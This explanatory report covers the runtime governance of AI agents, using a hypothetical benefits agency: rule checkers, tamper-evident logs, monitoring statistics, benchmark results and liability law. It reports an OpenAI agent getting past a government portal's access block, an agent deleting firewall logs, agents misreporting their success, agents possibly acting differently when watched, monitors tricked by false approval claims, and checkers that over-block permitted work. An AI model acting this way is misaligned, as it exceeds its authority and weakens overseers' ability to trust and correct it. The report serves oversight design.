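AgenticRei intercepts each action an agent attempts and reduces it to an actor, an action and an object, such as "grant agent, pay, application 3120". A logic program outside the language model compares this with the rules. AgenticRei forbids any action that no rule permits. The surrounding software then either carries out the action or tells the agent which policy the action would violate.

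When the woman with the emptied account applies again in March, the ban on second grants conflicts with a permission to pay if a caseworker has found exceptional circumstances. AgenticRei resolves this with a further written rule that gives one of them priority. According to Joshi and colleagues, one common alternative resolves conflicts by the order in which rules load, and another always gives the prohibition priority. A written priority is easier for a lawyer to find and dispute. The permission also applies only if the agent presents a digital approval from an authority named in the policy, so the agent's claim to have approval is not enough.

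Joshi and colleagues also show how to write a rule for a whole category. A ban on reading health records covers every type of record that someone has classified as a health record, including types added later. The grant agency could ban "data that reveals nationality" in the same way and put passport numbers in that category.

Joshi and colleagues tested only the speed of the checks, not how many unlawful acts the rules would stop. Each check took less than ten milliseconds on a single computer. At that speed, running ten checks on each of 5,000 applications a day would take about eight minutes of computing, so an agency cannot plausibly cite delay as a reason to do without a checker. The prototype only simulates the verification of digital approvals. It also gives the agent duties with deadlines and raises an alarm if a deadline passes, but it does not enforce those duties.

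In plain pseudo-code, three rules for the grant agent might look like this:

```
RULE 1: SPENDING CAP
when the agent proposes a payment:
    if the amount is missing or above €1,000:
        block the payment

RULE 2: NO USE OF NATIONALITY
when the agent requests data or proposes a decision:
    if the request or the stated grounds include
    nationality or a field that reveals it:
        block the step
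        alert a supervisor

RULE 3: REASONS WITHIN FIVE WORKING DAYS
when a decision takes effect:
    unless the applicant received the full amount:
        set a deadline in five working days
        if there is no proof of dispatch by then:
            alert a caseworker
            hold the agent's further refusals
```

The first rule fully captures the €1,000 limit. The second hides the nationality field from the agent, but the agent may still infer nationality from a name or a foreign bank account. If the law requires lawful residence, the register can return yes or no without revealing the applicant's passport.

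The third rule can show that a letter went out, but not that the reasons in it are true. The agency could make the rule stricter by releasing a refusal only together with its reasons. It should not do the same for payments, because they would then have to wait for a letter.

### A log that the agent cannot edit

The log entry for the man's €600 might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Application 3120, received 4 March, 9:12 |
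| Agent | Grant agent, with the versions of its model and tools |
| Authority | Agency's mandate for hardship payments, valid until 30 June |
| Proposed act | Pay €600 to the account on the form |
| Facts and sources | Balance €140 (bank statement); no earlier grant (ledger) |
| Rules applied | Spending cap and twelve-month bar, version 14 |
| Result | Allowed at 9:14 without human approval |
| Outcome | Bank confirmed the transfer at 9:15 |

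*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes one such record per decision, with a link to the original request and the policy clauses that produced the decision. The rule version matters because a court that hears a case in September has to know which limits applied in March. AgenticRei stores a digital fingerprint of the rules in force, but records only the names of the data fields, not their values. Its log might show that the checker used the man's bank balance, but not that the balance was €140.

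An auditor who finds such a gap should not assume that the agent complied. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) treats whether an agent followed a policy as undecidable if a required field is missing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for more detail, including the plans an agent rejected. This could help investigators locate a mistake, if the agent's account of its plans is accurate.

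The checker should write the log, and the agent should be unable to change it. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a malicious insider asks a software-updating agent to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The guidance recommends that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any request to delete them.

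People can tamper with a log too. *aiAuthZ* makes this visible by giving each entry a number and a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes entry 3,120 from "refused" to "paid", the entry no longer matches its hash. If they also replace that hash, the hash of entry 3,121 no longer matches. An administrator with full control could still recalculate the whole chain. The agency can expose this by depositing the latest hash every evening with another body, such as the national audit office.

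A hash chain cannot reveal an act that nobody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* therefore proposes testing whether the log is complete by comparing it with a record that the agent does not write. For payments, this could be the bank statement. If the bank lists 4,000 transfers and the log only 3,998, two payments bypassed the checker or the log is faulty. Refusals do not appear on the bank statement, so the agency has to compare the applications it received with those it has decided or still has open.

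A complete log is also a privacy risk, because it may hold thousands of people's bank details. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls such a log a high-value target. With the *aiAuthZ* design, the agency can erase the encrypted personal details after the appeal period ends and still keep the entry and its place in the chain.

### Patterns that no single decision shows

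Acts that are harmless on their own can be unlawful in combination. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a confidential database and then sends an email outside the organisation. Checking either step alone would reveal nothing wrong. Similarly, the grant agent could split €1,800 into two payments of €900, each below the cap. The checker can prevent this if it adds up what a household has already received.

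Other patterns become visible only after many decisions. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, a technical standard for the Australian government, requires agencies to monitor both individual agents and the system as a whole. It suggests watching for sequences of actions and for drift away from the agent's goals. It also recommends a central "control tower" that shows which agents are running and how they perform.

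Monitoring should include comparing refusal rates between groups. Suppose 600 of the day's applicants are foreign nationals and the agent refuses 26% of them, compared with 20% of the other 4,400. If the two groups had the same underlying chance of refusal, a gap this large would appear on fewer than one day in 1,000. The groups may differ in income or rent, so the gap does not prove discrimination. The agency should next compare applicants in similar situations and have people read their files. For this it needs nationality data, which it must store where the monitoring software can read it but the agent cannot.

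Drift, a gradual change in how the agent behaves, is harder to identify because the applicants change as well. If refusals rise from 20% in January to 24% in April, the agent may have drifted, or fewer applicants may be behind on their heating bills. The agency can find out which by having the agent decide the same 500 old files every week, without sending the results to anyone. The files stay the same, so any change in the decisions beyond the agent's usual variation comes from the system.

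### How many files to check, and how soon

Refusal rates do not show whether individual decisions are right, so reviewers also need to read a random sample. If a share *e* of all decisions is wrong, the probability that *n* randomly chosen files contain no error is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find at least one error with 95% probability, the agency has to bring this down to 0.05 or less, which requires

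*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *e*).

| Share of wrong decisions | Files to check | Time at ten minutes a file |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 10 hours |
| 2% | 149 | 25 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 499 hours |

The agency's ten reviewers could check 299 files in one day. Checking for an error that affects one decision in a thousand would take all ten of them more than a week. The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, they need to check 598 files. Even if reviewers find nothing in 299 files, the agent may still be getting nearly 1% of its decisions wrong, which is almost 50 a day.

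The agency can save work by sampling the decisions where errors do the most harm. Suppose it refuses 1,000 applications a day and 50 of those refusals are wrong. At that 5% error rate, a random sample of 59 refusals has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong refusal.

How soon the agency checks matters as much as how many files it reads. If the agent makes 5,000 decisions a day, gets 2% of them wrong and nobody finds out for 30 days, it makes

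5,000 × 0.02 × 30 = 3,000 wrong decisions.

If reviewers discover the fault after one day, the number is 100.

A single error doesn't show that an agent has developed a new fault, because the agent probably always makes some mistakes. Suppose the error rate doubles from 1% to 2%. Reviewers who read 420 files a day would then expect about eight errors a day instead of four, but even at the old rate, chance can produce eight on a bad day. Over five days they would expect 42 errors instead of 21, and a difference that large is much less likely to be due to chance. By then the fault would have caused about 250 extra wrong decisions.

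### Stopping the agent and reopening cases

Public descriptions of agents explain how to record their actions far more often than how to stop or undo them. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents, mostly research papers. Of these, 37 gave clear information about records of the agent's activity, 6 about the points where someone can intervene, and 2 about recovery from errors. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so the sample is not representative, and developers may have controls they do not describe.

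With an outside checker, the agency can suspend the agent by withdrawing its authority, after which every new order fails. The agency must also deal with acts already under way. If a refusal takes effect at 5 p.m. unless a caseworker objects, switching off the agent at 4 p.m. does not stop the refusal. Bucci and Lu point out that an act may be in progress when someone withdraws the authority for it. The agency should decide beforehand whether to let such acts finish and how to record them.

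Software can also pause the agent automatically when it detects something unusual, but false alarms limit how often this is sensible. If the agency tracks 40 measures and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, at least one goes off about every third day. Shutting down the whole agent each time would leave thousands of people waiting. The agency could respond in stages:

- alert a supervisor if the refusal rate is unusual
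- hold all refusals if reviewers confirm a cluster of errors
- suspend the agent if a payment has bypassed the checker

A hold helps only if it comes before the action. Shi and DiFranzo write that a checkpoint after a payment "records consent too late". The agency could hold the day's payments and release them at 4 p.m., after software has compared the totals with those of previous days. Families who face eviction the next morning would need an exception. Holding refusal letters overnight would delay appeals by a day, but it would let the agency withdraw a faulty batch before anyone receives it.

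Some acts cannot be undone. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. An institution should test how to reverse an act before letting an agent do it alone.

The Digital Transformation Agency also wants agencies to be able to return a system to its last known safe state. This repairs the software, but the people it wrongly refused still don't have their grants. After 30 days, the grant agency would have to search 150,000 decisions for the 3,000 wrong ones. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take ten reviewers about 357 working days. If the log records which documents the agent used, and the fault affects only one employer's payslips, the agency might narrow the search to 4,000 files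 and finish in under ten days. It should start with applicants who were facing eviction and not wait for them to complain.

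## How much does such monitoring catch?

In recent tests, AI agents without an added monitor followed the stated rules in about nine out of ten attempts, and the best added checks stopped many of the breaches. The tests used company policies and simulated customers. *CompliBench* (2026) notes that annotating real customer conversations is expensive and that privacy rules often restrict it. The results are so far removed from a benefits agency's work that they are weak evidence of how often its agent would break the law, but they help show which checks work and what drawbacks they have.

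### Agents without an added monitor

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), from the software company Salesforce, tested 16 AI systems on 555 tasks from areas such as customer support, payments and travel. In 165 of these tasks, the rules prohibited something specific, such as using a certain tool, changing a record the task did not cover or using another customer's identifiers. The systems obeyed every prohibition in 2,408 of their 2,640 attempts at these 165 tasks, or 91.2%.

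The agents obeyed every prohibition and completed the task correctly in only 66.8% of attempts. In about another quarter, they obeyed every prohibition but got something else wrong. Banerjee and colleagues point out that an agent may avoid a forbidden action because it did nothing, or because it never had access to the relevant tool. For example, an agent that handles hardship grants could lose every fourth application and still never make an unlawful payment.

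An agent's own messages don't reliably show what it did. For four of the systems, judging by the replies alone would have overstated the success rate by about 11 percentage points. One agent charged a customer $15.50 twice. Its reply and its list of actions passed inspection, and the mistake appeared only in the customer's loyalty points, which had doubled.

### What an added check changes

In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) compared two kinds of checks on 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, a public test with simulated customers. In 24 tasks, the customer wanted something the airline's policy forbids, so the agent should refuse. In the other 26, the agent should change a booking after completing certain steps.

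One check, ToolGuard, is ordinary program code that examines the details of a proposed change. The other, PolicyGuard, is a second language model that reads the policy and the whole conversation, and if it blocks a change, it tells the agent what is missing. The agents attempted each task four times, and the table counts only tasks they got right all four times.

| Agent's model | Correct refusals, of 24: no check | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard | Correct changes, of 26: no check | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
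|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 18 | 21 | 24 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 | 24 | 24 | 13 | 5 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 | 19 | 24 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, ToolGuard led to one more correct refusal and eight fewer permitted changes. It had no access to the conversation, while 29 of the policy's 43 requirements depended on earlier events, such as the customer confirming the new flight. The benefits agency's outside checker could have the same weakness. It might verify that a refusal cites a missing payslip but have no access to the chat in which the applicant already explained that her employer went bankrupt.

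PolicyGuard also blocked many changes that customers were entitled to. With GPT 5.4, it stopped about 95 of 233 attempts to change a booking in tasks where a change was allowed, compared with 161 of 219 for ToolGuard (estimated from the published figures). Some of these blocks were probably right, because an agent can propose a permitted change before asking for confirmation. The agent often recovered, but the average conversation in these tasks grew from 19 turns to about 23 with PolicyGuard and 25 with ToolGuard.

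The only published tests of PolicyGuard so far come from its developers, who also ran this test of the rival ToolGuard. PolicyGuard's results were much weaker on telecom tasks. Of the 88 that called for a refusal, GPT 5.4 got 8 right every time without PolicyGuard and 9 with it. PolicyGuard is also easier to manipulate than a checker that sees only a payment order, because it reads the conversation. When customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request, GPT 5.4's correct refusals with PolicyGuard fell from 24 to 21, still more than the 18 without it.

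All three models now have successors, which may break fewer rules. Capable agents may also behave differently when monitored, so good test results may not carry over to everyday use.

### Rules that people and models read differently

A monitor can check a cap of €1,000 exactly, but "reasonable", "proportionate" and "exceptional" resist translation into code just as "serious need" does.

Even a numerical rule can be read in different ways. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Shay, Hartzog and colleagues (2013) asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits. Each worked alone with the same speed data from a commute of about an hour. Some programs issued no tickets, while another issued one for every reading above the limit. The programmers had to decide whether to tolerate a brief excess and whether ten readings in a row were one offence or ten. A group given a specification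 reviewed by lawyers produced more similar programs, but differences remained.

Language models disagree in similar ways. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026), from the travel technology company Amadeus, examined the airline policy used in the PolicyGuard tests and found that 7 of the 50 tasks depended on clauses with more than one defensible reading. For example, the policy bars passengers from changing a basic economy flight but lets them upgrade to a better cabin, where changes are allowed. It doesn't specify whether a passenger may upgrade in order to change the flight. GPT-5 tended to look for such workarounds, while Kimi-K2-Thinking usually refused them, but the test accepts only one answer as correct.

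This makes PolicyGuard's results less certain. It raised overall success by three to six airline tasks, fewer than the seven with disputed answers. Every version was tested on the same tasks, so the comparison is still useful, but part of the gain could come from a monitor happening to interpret a clause as the test's designers did.

A later version of the test revised all seven tasks but not the policy. According to Cao, the correct answer is now to allow the upgrade workaround in one task and refuse it in another, with different customer instructions to justify each answer. A benefits agency could make the same mistake by correcting its agent one complaint at a time. It might tell the agent to count an emptied joint account as exceptional in March and to disregard one in May. With a general clarification, the agent would treat both applicants alike, provided that the officials who hold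 the discretion write the clarification and leave room for cases they did not foresee.

Software sometimes removes an ambiguity by accident. The retail part of the same test also had unclear clauses, but they caused no trouble because the ordering system rejected any second change to an order. That is harmless if customers can still get what they are entitled to. In a benefits office, a form that accepts only one application per year would prevent disputes over what "exceptional circumstances" means, but it would also stop people who qualify from claiming them.

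Kang and colleagues also had a language model turn the airline policy into a checklist. Agents completed 44% of attempts at permitted changes when PolicyGuard had both the policy and the checklist and could treat items as not applicable. They completed 29% when it had only the checklist and enforced it strictly. The checklist left out context that PolicyGuard needed to recognise when a requirement did not apply.

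A monitor cannot detect some breaches, even of a clear rule, because it lacks the decisive fact. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) presents test cases of this kind, in which the business data gives no hint of the problem. In the benefits agency, an applicant's bank account might be frozen in a fraud investigation known only to another department. The agent and its monitor would both see an ordinary application. Reading it more carefully would not help the monitor, which would need access to the list of frozen accounts.

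When Wu and Gong checked all 600 recorded runs by hand, they changed 32 of the original labels, or 5.3%. Errors at that rate can distort a monitor's measured catch rate when violations are rare. If only one grant in 200 is unlawful, a reference set with 5% wrong labels could contain ten times as many labelling mistakes as unlawful grants. For a word like "exceptional", the agency would first have to find out how often its own lawyers agree on whether it applies.

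### 122 alerts a day

Suppose that the agent pays 5,000 grants in a day and 25 of them are unlawful. A monitor catches 90% of the unlawful grants but also flags 2% of the lawful ones:

- real alerts: 25 × 0.90 = 22.5
- false alarms: 4,975 × 0.02 = 99.5

Staff therefore get about 122 alerts, of which 22 or 23 are real. In general, if a share *p* of grants is unlawful and the monitor flags a share *s* of those and a share *f* of the lawful ones, the share of alerts that are real is

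*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Only about 18% of the alarms here are real, because lawful grants are so much more common than unlawful ones. Benchmarks can hide this effect. Almost half of the airline tasks called for a refusal, compared with only one grant in 200 here.

The monitor is still worth having. Checking 122 alerts at ten minutes each takes about 20 hours, which occupies three of the agency's ten reviewers, and they would find up to 22 or 23 unlawful grants. If they read 122 random files instead, they would probably find one or none. But there is a 36% chance that five alerts in a row are all false, and after a few weeks of this a reviewer may start to dismiss them. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the real alerts, they stop 18 of the 25 unlawful grants.

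Reducing false alarms would help more than raising the catch rate. If the monitor caught 99% of unlawful grants, only about 20% of its alerts would be real. If it instead flagged 0.5% of lawful grants rather than 2%, 47% of its alerts would be real. The share of real alerts also falls as the agent makes fewer unlawful grants. If the agent made five a day, staff would have to check about 104 alerts to find four or five of them.

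The agency could run a second monitor on the flagged grants. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 22 alerts would remain and 20 of them would be real, but two more unlawful grants would be missed. If both monitors run on the same model and misread the same payslips, however, the second will repeat most of the first one's false alarms.

If the monitor holds payment on flagged grants, about 100 families a day wait for money they are entitled to so that the agency can examine 22 or 23 payments it should not make. When a family faces eviction, the agency could pay before checking the grant.

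### The Medicare portal: twelve weeks until a warning

A monitor is of limited use if it catches a breach months later. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. No Australian body had given the agent any authority. OpenAI had told it to research medical spending as part of an internal test, and when the portal blocked its access to some information, it found a way around the block.

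The damage was small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". The delays were long, as documents tabled in parliament show. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* give these dates:

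- **18 June:** the agent gains access, in the early hours of 19 June Australian time.
- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team documents the breach during a review of past agent runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.
- **11 September:** staff first notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** they confirm that the portal has a vulnerability.

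The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

OpenAI had the necessary records all along, since its staff later found the breach in them, but for almost eight weeks nobody checked them for one. The further four-week delay was the result of a human decision. OpenAI told ITPro that it had been "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). At a parliamentary hearing in October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learned to inform those affected even when it has only partial information.

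Services Australia could have detected the intrusion itself but did not. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will also examine why government systems failed.

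OpenAI says it now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm if they misuse the internet. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said this had let the company alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That is a large improvement if it is typical, but it is one case and the company's own account. Searching old records is expensive. OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day on its review of past incidents.

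Sixty working days passed between the break-in and the email. If the benefits agency took that long to discover a fault that caused 25 unlawful grants a day, it would have paid 1,500 of them. It could avoid some of the delay by deciding in advance who reads the alerts, how soon they must act and whom they must tell before they have all the facts.

### The reduced-supervision paradox

Shi and DiFranzo describe a more general problem they call the reduced-supervision paradox. An agent is useful because nobody has to watch every step, but someone still has to verify what it does. That work moves into the software around the agent, which should limit its permissions, interrupt it, check its results and help repair mistakes. If the software only records what happened, the work falls to users and other affected people, often too late to change the outcome, and an institution can have excellent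 records of an agent without anyone being able to challenge it effectively.

Shi and DiFranzo's evidence comes from 63 public documents, in which records of an agent's activity were far easier to find than ways to stop the agent or undo its actions. Only four clearly described a checker independent of the agent. Only one clearly described how an affected person could challenge an action, and it was a general work on designing contestable AI rather than an account of a running agent. Shi and DiFranzo found the same pattern when they counted research papers and other documents separately.

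One person did most of the classification, and there is no measure of how far a second reader would have agreed. A second reader could have changed the totals, because many documents fell into a middle category. For example, 6 documents clearly described a point where someone could intervene, and another 40 did so partly. If a more generous reader had counted half of those 40 as clear, the total would have been 26, much closer to the 37 with clear records. The gap for challenges by affected people is harder to attribute to strict classification, because even a generous count would leave many documents without a usable route for such challenges.

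The study did not test whether any of the published controls work, and it includes no data from users or affected people. Shi and DiFranzo propose experiments that vary when a person is asked for approval and how independent the checker is.

In the PolicyGuard tests, GPT 5.4's correct refusals rose from 18 of 24 to 20 when it reviewed its own proposed actions against the policy and checklist, and to all 24 when a separate copy of the model did the review. Separating the roles seems to have helped even without a different model, but the evidence is limited, and two copies can still share the same misunderstanding.

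The claim that affected people end up checking the agent's decisions remains untested. The benefits agency could test it by finding 200 applicants whom its agent wrongly refused, counting how many noticed the mistake, appealed and received their money, and then paying the rest.

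## Who answers when an agent acts unlawfully?

If an AI agent wrongly refuses an application, the applicant has to complain to a person or an organisation, because the agent has no money, no job to lose and no standing in court. Several organisations contributed to the decision, and each can blame another.

Suppose one supermarket chain's payslips show the total earned since January next to the month's pay, and the benefits agency's agent mistakes the total for the monthly wage. Over 30 days it refuses 3,000 families who were entitled to an average of €600 each, or €1.8 million in all.

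### Who could have stopped it

| Who | What they could have done | What may have got in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Measure how often the model misreads tables, and tell customers | It does not know what each customer will use the model for |
| System builder | Test the agent on many employers' payslips, and compare wages with deposits on the bank statement | Its test files came from other employers |
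| Benefits agency | Have staff check refusals, or read a daily sample | It bought the agent to save staff time |
| Supervising official | Suspend the agent when refusals rose | She had no authority to stop it |
| Applicant | Appeal and point out the mistake | The letter only told her that her income was too high |

The builder could have prevented the fault most easily, and the agency could have found it within days. The applicant could at most have saved her own grant. The official's name may be on the file, but she had little control over what went wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

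### What the law on human agents can teach

People have long relied on agents they cannot fully supervise, such as brokers, lawyers and company directors. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) draws on the economics of such relationships and on agency law, the common law rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. He uses both to identify where delegation to an AI agent is likely to go wrong, without claiming that the legal rules apply directly to software.

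An agent usually has information that its principal lacks, which economists call information asymmetry. The grant agent, for example, has the payslip and the wage it read there, while the agency may see only a refusal. Because of this asymmetry, a human agent must tell the principal about important facts. This duty is hard to apply to software because researchers cannot yet reliably establish what information a model has or whether it reports that information accurately.

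Agents also need discretion, because no instruction covers every case. Kolt's example is an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, with no guidance on which customers it may target or how. Under agency law, a human agent is expected to work out what the principal would reasonably want, and sometimes to ask. Developers could train AI agents to be uncertain about their principal's goals, so that they ask more often. But each question uses some of the time that delegation was meant to save.

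Finally, a human agent owes the principal loyalty. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. But they may still serve the company that built them, for example by using a customer's confidential data for marketing. If the benefits agency pays its supplier for each application closed without staff, the supplier earns more when the agent refuses a doubtful application than when it passes it to a caseworker.

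The usual ways of keeping agents in line work less well on software:

- **Incentives:** a bonus or a fine means nothing to an agent unless its developers make it value money, and then it has a conflict of interest with its principal. Many failures are also failures of competence, and no bonus would have taught the grant agent to read the payslip.
- **Monitoring:** people struggle to check a system that is faster than they are and that they bought to outperform them. Other AI agents can do the checking, but they may have the same weaknesses.
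- **Enforcement:** a principal can dismiss or sue a human agent, who may also lose a licence or a good reputation. The agency can only switch its agent off, and then thousands of applications pile up.

Kolt proposes three principles instead. Inclusivity would require developers to design agents that take account of people other than the user, here the applicants. Visibility would require real-time monitoring, logs, identifiers that show when an agent is involved, and access to the underlying models for outside auditors. Under liability, courts or legislators would divide responsibility according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. Kolt rejects a test based only on control, because an operator could then escape liability by controlling its agent less.

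He also sees a risk in holding specialised agents to a higher standard of care than general ones. Large developers might stop building specialised agents and leave fields like benefits or medicine to smaller companies with less money for safety.

Kolt's test for liability would be of little use to a family with a €600 claim. The family would have to find out what the model provider, the builder and the agency each knew, and each organisation has lawyers who would blame the other two. The test works better for dividing the cost between those organisations once one of them has paid the family.

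### The agent as a tool

A simpler view avoids this problem by treating the agent as a tool, like a calculator, and holding whoever deploys it responsible for everything it does. *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's small claims tribunal, comes close to this view. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. Another page on the site correctly ruled this out. When Moffatt claimed the difference, the airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

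The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information from a chatbot rather than an action by an agent. But its reasoning applies at least as well to an AI agent that refuses a grant in an agency's name. Albania's Constitutional Court likewise took the view that responsibility stays with the body to which the law gave the power.

If the agency pays for all the losses, a builder that skipped a cheap test pays nothing and has little reason to run it next time. Defenders of the tool view can reply that the agency chose the product and can require the builder by contract to cover such losses. A national agency probably has the bargaining power to insist on this, but a small town that buys a general assistant on standard terms does not, so it would need a right against the supplier that the terms cannot exclude. The tool view therefore lets the applicant bring a claim against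 the right party, the agency, but it does not settle who should finally bear the cost.

It also offers her nothing if the law protects the deployer from being sued.

### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a gap in liability with a prison in a US state that has very strong immunity from lawsuits. A warden forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden personally, and the state will probably pay on the warden's behalf. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same, the prisoner cannot sue the agent, because it is not a "person" under the relevant statute. The medical staff are not liable because the agent deceived them, and the state is immune. The prisoner might try suing the official who put the agent in charge, but he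 would probably have to show that this official knew of the danger and ignored it.

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights or making them legal persons. Developers would have to design agents to refuse illegal acts, even when their principal orders them. Before deploying an agent for high-stakes government work, an agency would have to demonstrate that the agent refuses such acts. Courts could also set aside official directives from agents not designed this way.

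The proposal is meant to replace a safeguard that automation removes. A human official may refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prosecution. O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent that is loyal but indifferent to the law an "AI henchman". It avoids illegal acts only when they might get its principal into trouble.

A law-following agent might have refused to average incomes under Robodebt. Following the law would not have helped the 3,000 families, because the grant agent correctly applied the law to a wrong figure that made their incomes appear too high. The proposal protects against unlawful orders and methods much better than against honest mistakes.

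Critics can object that such an agent, and indirectly the company that trained it, would have a veto over the government's reading of the law. Even Robodebt's averaging was supported by some legal advice for a time. O'Keefe and colleagues leave much of this open. They suggest that an agent could predict how a court would rule, but many disputes inside government never reach a court. They also ask whether refusals would intrude on the US president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and how to prevent a single judge from changing the behaviour of every government agent at once.

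Legislators could limit the problem by confining the duty to central rules, such as those of constitutional and criminal law. They could also define refusal as handing the matter to a named official. If she orders the payment or denial anyway, she has to sign for it herself, so a person can be held responsible.

It is also uncertain whether developers can build such agents reliably. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, critically examines the proposal's legal basis and technical feasibility. Certification before deployment would not detect an agent that obeys the law only in tests.

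### What a refused family can claim now

There is no known ruling from 2026 on whether an institution must compensate someone for an AI agent's unlawful decision. In the closest case, which concerned shopping, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity in March 2026 to keep its Comet browser's agent out of Amazon customers' accounts. She thought Amazon would probably succeed in arguing that the agent needed permission from Amazon as well as from the customer. An appeals court soon suspended the order. Amazon had sued Perplexity rather than the software, and plaintiffs in such disputes will probably continue to sue the company behind the agent.

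The older rules on unlawful decisions apply to public bodies, and they make compensation harder to get than many people expect. In England, the House of Lords held in *X v Bedfordshire County Council* (1995) that a breach of public law does not by itself entitle anyone to damages. A refused family would also have to prove something like negligence, deliberate abuse of power or a breach of human rights.

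In Germany, the state is liable if an official culpably breaches a duty owed to the claimant. Software cannot be culpable, so the family would have to show that officials chose, configured or supervised the agent carelessly. The family can lose the claim if it carelessly failed to appeal, so the reasons given in the refusal letter are important.

The family could also seek compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR, which covers damage caused by a breach of data protection law. They could argue that the agency recorded a false income and so breached its duty to keep personal data accurate. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that claimants must prove they suffered damage, but that the damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness.

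The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products, expressly including software and AI systems, that are placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. Both the builder of the grant agent and the provider of a defective model inside it could be liable.

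But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of private data. A missing €600 is a purely financial loss, so it is not covered. If a child falls ill in a flat that the family could not heat, there might be a claim, but a court would first have to accept that a wrong decision about money makes software unsafe. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

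### Appeal, group action or reopening

Even generous rules on damages would work badly for the 3,000 families. Suing over €600 can easily cost more than that, and many families do not know that the agency made a mistake. Damages also do little to deter the agency if few people claim them. If 5% of the families recover their €600, the agency pays €90,000 and keeps €1.71 million that it owes.

The families' chances depend heavily on who has to take the first step. The shares of families who appeal or join in this comparison are assumptions, as are the 25% in legal costs for the group action:

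| Remedy | Who must act | Families reached | Total they receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual appeal | Each family; 5% do, and all win | 150 | €90,000 |
| Group action | A lawyer or association; 30% of families join | 900 | €405,000 |
| Reopening by the agency | The agency | 3,000 | €1.8 million |

A group action would do better if it included everyone who does not opt out. It can also force an institution to disclose documents, and Robodebt's victims got their compensation through one. But it takes years, and many countries do not allow one against a benefits agency. The EU's rules on collective actions for consumers cover traders, and a benefits agency is not normally a trader.

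Of these remedies, only reopening helps families that never noticed the error. With a detailed log, the agency could finish the search in less than ten working days.

Germany's social code partly requires this. Under section 44 of its tenth book, an authority must correct a wrongful refusal of benefits even after the time for appeal has passed, and normally pay up to four years of arrears. But the duty arises when an error comes to light in a particular case, so it does not clearly oblige the agency to search for the other 2,999. A legislature could close this gap by making an institution search for similar cases as soon as it learns of a fault that probably affected more than one person.

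Appeals would then also alert the agency to the problem. The agent wrongly refuses 100 families a day, so if one appeal succeeded on day 10 and the agency immediately stopped the agent and searched for other wrongful refusals, it would prevent 2,000 of them.

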